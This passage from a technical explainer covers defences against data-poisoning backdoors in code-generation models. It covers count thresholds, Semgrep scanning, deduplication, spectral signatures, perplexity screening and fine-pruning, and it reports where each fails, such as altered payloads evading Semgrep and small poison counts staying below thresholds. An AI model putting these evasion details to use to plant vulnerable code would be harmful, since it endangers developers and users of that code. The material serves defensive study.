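The defender then inspects any call whose actual count exceeds three times the expected count plus 10. The factor of three allows for differences between collections, and the extra 10 prevents alarms when a call with an expected count near zero appears a few times. Both numbers are arbitrary for this example.

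| Payload | Expected count | Threshold | Poisoned files needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 1 | 13 | about 12 |
| YAML | 11 | 44 | about 33 |
| Path traversal | 66 | 207 | about 141 |

With 160 poisoned files, all three attacks would exceed the threshold, though path traversal would do so only narrowly. With 100, the rule would still flag the Flask and YAML payloads but miss path traversal.

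The rule becomes less sensitive as the training set grows. In a set of 800,000 files, the thresholds would be about 37, 350 and 1,977. Adding 160 poisoned files would bring the counts to 169, 273 and 816, so only the Flask payload would exceed its threshold. The attack might still work almost as well, since Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough when the trigger was distinctive. Screening new data in batches of 80,000 files helps. Even if the 160 poisoned files were divided evenly among ten batches, each would contain about 17 Flask payloads, still above the threshold of 13.

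Defenders should count how often each call appears both before and after removing near-duplicates. In the 2024 experiment, the 160 poisoned files came from only 10 originals. If near-deduplication kept one copy of each, the Flask count would fall from 161 to 11, too low to raise an alarm, although 10 poisoned files would remain. The defender would already know from the first count which call to look for.

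Most alarms will be false. Calls to a new library have a reference count of zero, so the rule flags any that occur more than 10 times. A changed interface can also cause false alarms. The YAML payload names its loader explicitly, so its count would rise without any attack if a new version of the library made that argument required. Dividing each count by the count of the secure alternative prevents alarms when a whole library becomes more popular, but not when programmers switch from one call to another.

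A defender can estimate the false alarm rate by applying the rule to two trusted collections from different years. Suppose the list contains 1,000 calls and 20 exceed the threshold. Reading 20 matching files for each of those calls means reading 400 files, which is manageable. But if only one collection in 100 contains an attack, and the rule always detects it, that rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the files and look for an ordinary cause, such as a new release that many unrelated projects have adopted.

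### Why common insecure code comes first

Common payloads deserve attention first because they are harder to detect by counting occurrences, and because models sometimes suggest them without any attack, as the clean CodeGen model did with the path traversal payload. The evidence that common payloads are also easier to implant is mixed.

Larger models also reproduce vulnerable patterns that are common in public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined a path traversal weakness that appears many times on GitHub. The researchers asked several popular chatbots to write code for the same task, and 76 of the 80 answers were vulnerable. When they asked the chatbots to secure their code, 42 were still vulnerable, and 56 were vulnerable when they asked for secure code from the start. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had learned the pattern from public code. They did not compare it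 with a rare weakness, so the results don't show how much the pattern's frequency contributed.

Asking for secure code made even less difference in *Broken by Default* (2026). Across five models and 50 prompts, explicit security instructions lowered the average share of vulnerable answers from 64.8% to 60.8%. They helped somewhat with authentication and cryptography, but hardly at all with memory allocation. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may respond better.

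Removing insecure code from the training data addresses the source of this problem. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) filtered a Python corpus with static analysis, which looks for known weaknesses without running the code. They kept only the functions with no detectable vulnerabilities, then trained one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original. The model trained on the filtered corpus produced code that had fewer security issues and worked about as well.

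This kind of filtering does not require the defender to decide whether an attacker or an honest programmer wrote an insecure call. It can also remove very little data, since the 598 payloads that Aghakhani and colleagues counted occur in at most 598 files, less than 0.1% of their collection. Removing those files would lose some harmless uses of `send_file`, and a filter for hundreds of weaknesses would remove more. But when calls are this rare, deleting every match takes less effort than working out which ones are malicious.

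### Why a low count does not clear a payload

An attack can succeed even when its payload is rare in public code. In the rerun by Yan and colleagues, SIMPLE made the Flask payload appear in as many suggestions as a payload found in 47 times as many files.

A low count in the training set itself does not rule out poisoning either. Exact-string searches miss payloads that an attacker has altered or partly withheld. For example, TROJANPUZZLE's 160 poisoned files would leave the count of the complete Flask payload at about 1. A broader search pattern may find some altered versions but will also return more harmless code.

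An attack can also succeed with fewer poisoned files than the rule allows. Wang, Yang and colleagues poisoned 8 of 10,000 functions, and CodeT5+ then wrote the false summary for more than 90% of functions with the trigger. Eight extra occurrences of a call would not exceed the threshold, because the rule always allows 10. A code-completion attack may need more than eight, but lowering the allowance to be safe would produce more false alarms.

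### Static analysis and near-duplicate removal

Static analysis works well against payloads in ordinary code. Aghakhani and colleagues applied a rule from the code scanner Semgrep and found every poisoned file that SIMPLE produced for the Flask payload. Rubel and colleagues tested Semgrep on seven payloads and wrote or extended the rules for five of them. For each payload, they scanned 2,800 poisoned files and 400 clean ones, first with the payload in plain code and then with it altered.

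| Payload | Files flagged, plain payload | Files flagged, altered payload |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, CWE-22 | 1,120 | 0 |
| SQL injection, CWE-89 | 2,320 | 80 |
| ECB encryption, CWE-327 | 2,380 | 0 |
| YAML loading, CWE-502 | 2,450 | 0 |
| Unverified certificates, CWE-295 | 2,730 | 0 |
| Low iteration count, CWE-916 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Flask, CWE-79 | 2,810 | 80 |

The 80 files in the last column contained other code that matched the rules, so Semgrep detected none of the altered payloads. It also missed most of the plain path traversal files, because the rule flags `send_file` only when a visitor can influence which file the program sends. Path traversal is therefore hard to detect with either counting or static analysis.

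Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a text search of the whole file can also find complete payloads in comments and documentation, which static analysers usually skip. However, the defender has to know what to search for.

Removing near-duplicates requires no such knowledge, and it would have removed most of the poisoned files in these experiments. However, attackers don't have to rely on copies. Rubel and colleagues repeated six of their attacks on the smallest model with almost no near-duplicates in the poisoned files. In four of them, the model still produced the payload in 46% to 64% of its suggestions. The YAML and certificate attacks weakened most, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because they had removed the copies or because the new files combined functions in unusual ways.

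### Looking for outliers

Defenders can also look for files that affect the model unusually. In the spectral signatures method, they train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation of each file, a long list of numbers. They then find the direction in which these representations vary most, discard the files that lie furthest along it, and retrain.

In tests by Rubel and colleagues, discarding 2% of the training files removed more than half of the poisoned ones for most attacks, and discarding about 3% removed 80%. But the method mainly detected near-duplicates. When the researchers used poisoned files with almost no near-duplicates, discarding 2% of the training files removed only 1.6% of the poisoned ones, which is no better than choosing files at random. Removing 80% of the poisoned files would have required discarding 86% of the training files.

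The method also failed when there were very few poisoned examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it on 8 poisoned functions among 10,000 and 20 among 300,000, and it found none. Earlier studies had reported precision above 90% at a poisoning rate of 1%. The test was strict because the researchers flagged only 1.5 times as many functions as they had poisoned, or 12 in the first set and 30 in the second. A defender who discarded more functions might have caught some of the poisoned ones, but would not know how many to discard.

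Rubel and colleagues also tried screening files by perplexity. Discarding the 2% of files with the highest perplexity removed at most 3.2% of the poison. A clean model assigns a rare payload low probability, but a file contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and only a few are surprising. In the earlier Flask example, the payload had a log-probability of −8.3. Spread over a file of 1,000 tokens, that adds about 0.008 to the average loss and raises perplexity by less than 1%. The researchers also looked for sudden jumps in perplexity from one token to the next, but would have had to discard more than half of the data to remove 80% of the poison.

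### Guidance on the sources of training data

Since defenders cannot reliably recognise poisoned files, public bodies have focused on where data comes from. In May 2025, US and Australian security agencies and other international partners published joint guidance on AI data security. It mainly covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). The first of its ten steps is to verify that sources are trusted and reliable, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. It also recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) urges developers and users of AI to "Know Your Supplier".

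This advice is easier to follow for a company's own records than for code from millions of public repositories. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since its owner signed it, but an attacker can sign a poisoned file too. Provenance records are more useful here because, if an alarm leads to one poisoned file, the defender can use them to find and remove everything else from the same repository or owner.

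Developers of code models seem to have published little about how they screen for poisoning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists auditing and cleaning the training data among the available safeguards, but says many problems in securing code models remain unresolved. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* calls detecting poisoned samples an open challenge, particularly when an attacker uses no trigger and replaces safe code with vulnerable code that does the same job.

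### Repairing a poisoned model

Fine-pruning is meant to remove the planted behaviour after training. The defender runs the model on clean files, disables the neurons that are least active, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. The defender hopes that some of the disabled neurons served only the attack.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried this on the path traversal attacks with 10,000 clean files, disabling 4% of the neurons they examined. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, attack@10 had dropped by 25 to 30 percentage points but was still 55% for SIMPLE, 52.5% for COVERT and 25% for TROJANPUZZLE. Disabling 8% gave similar results. The models also became slightly worse at ordinary programming problems.

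Pruning may not have caused much of that drop. When the researchers continued training on the poisoned data for ten epochs, attack@10 fell even lower than after fine-pruning. That run involved more training steps, so the two results are not directly comparable, but further training alone can evidently weaken these attacks.

The defence is also weaker if poisoned files are mixed in with the clean ones. With ten poisoned files added to the 10,000 clean ones, attack@10 was 80%, 80% and 55% after three epochs, compared with 70%, 72.5% and 37.5% without them.

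Rubel and colleagues had much better results with 3 GB of clean code, roughly 30 times the size of 10,000 average files. The table shows the share of suggestions that contained the payload when 4% of the smallest model's neurons were disabled.

| Payload and attack | Before, with trigger | After, with trigger | After, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, copying version | 66% | 12% | 11% |
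| Low iteration count, copying version | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| Path traversal, harder version | 64% | 7% | 9% |
| ECB encryption, harder version | 57% | 7% | 6% |
| YAML loading, harder version | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Unverified certificates, harder version | 17% | 4% | 2% |

After clean fine-tuning, the trigger made little difference for any payload except the low iteration count. But the path traversal payload still appeared in about a tenth of suggestions, with or without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model to write what honest programmers write, which can include common insecure calls.

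The drawback is that the method needs trustworthy code. The researchers' original fine-tuning set was also about 3 GB, so a defender with enough clean data for the repair could have fine-tuned the model on that data to begin with. The method is more useful to someone who receives a finished model from elsewhere and cannot control its training.

### Checking the model and its suggestions

A defender who suspects a finished model can try to recover the payload from its behaviour. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT, a scanner for language models in general, recovered the payload from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned code models, even when it started with the payload's first token. BAIT looks for consistent tokens, but a poisoned code model may produce the same vulnerable structure with different names each time.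 The paper proposes looking for recurring vulnerabilities instead.

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can also compare how likely each version is to produce known insecure calls in their usual contexts. An increase from 0.1% to 20% would be a clear warning, even if the complete payload never appeared in the training files. This check could miss an attack that uses a separate trigger, because ordinary test prompts would not contain the trigger.

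Changing the sampling settings is less dependable. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend higher temperatures, which nearly halved the success of some weak attacks on CodeT5, but the settings hardly mattered at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above. If a rare payload is still less likely than the secure alternative, a higher temperature can make the model produce it more often, as happened with the Flask payload after one epoch of SIMPLE in the 2023 experiment.

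Checking each suggestion before the developer accepts it has an advantage over screening the training data, because the model has to write the payload out in full for the attack to work, even if the attacker disguised it in the poisoned files. In tests by Rubel and colleagues, Semgrep flagged none of the disguised payloads. When the researchers used the plain version, the number of files Semgrep flagged was at least 83% of the number poisoned for six of the seven weaknesses. Those tests used complete files, and the rate may be lower for unfinished code in an editor. Path traversal would again be the hardest to catch.

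Aghakhani and colleagues also call for testing suggestions before they reach programmers, but did not measure how well this works. They point out that an attacker may want something other than a vulnerability. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's, and a security scanner would find nothing wrong with the resulting code. Counting the libraries that training files import and comparing the counts with those in a reference corpus could reveal such an attack.
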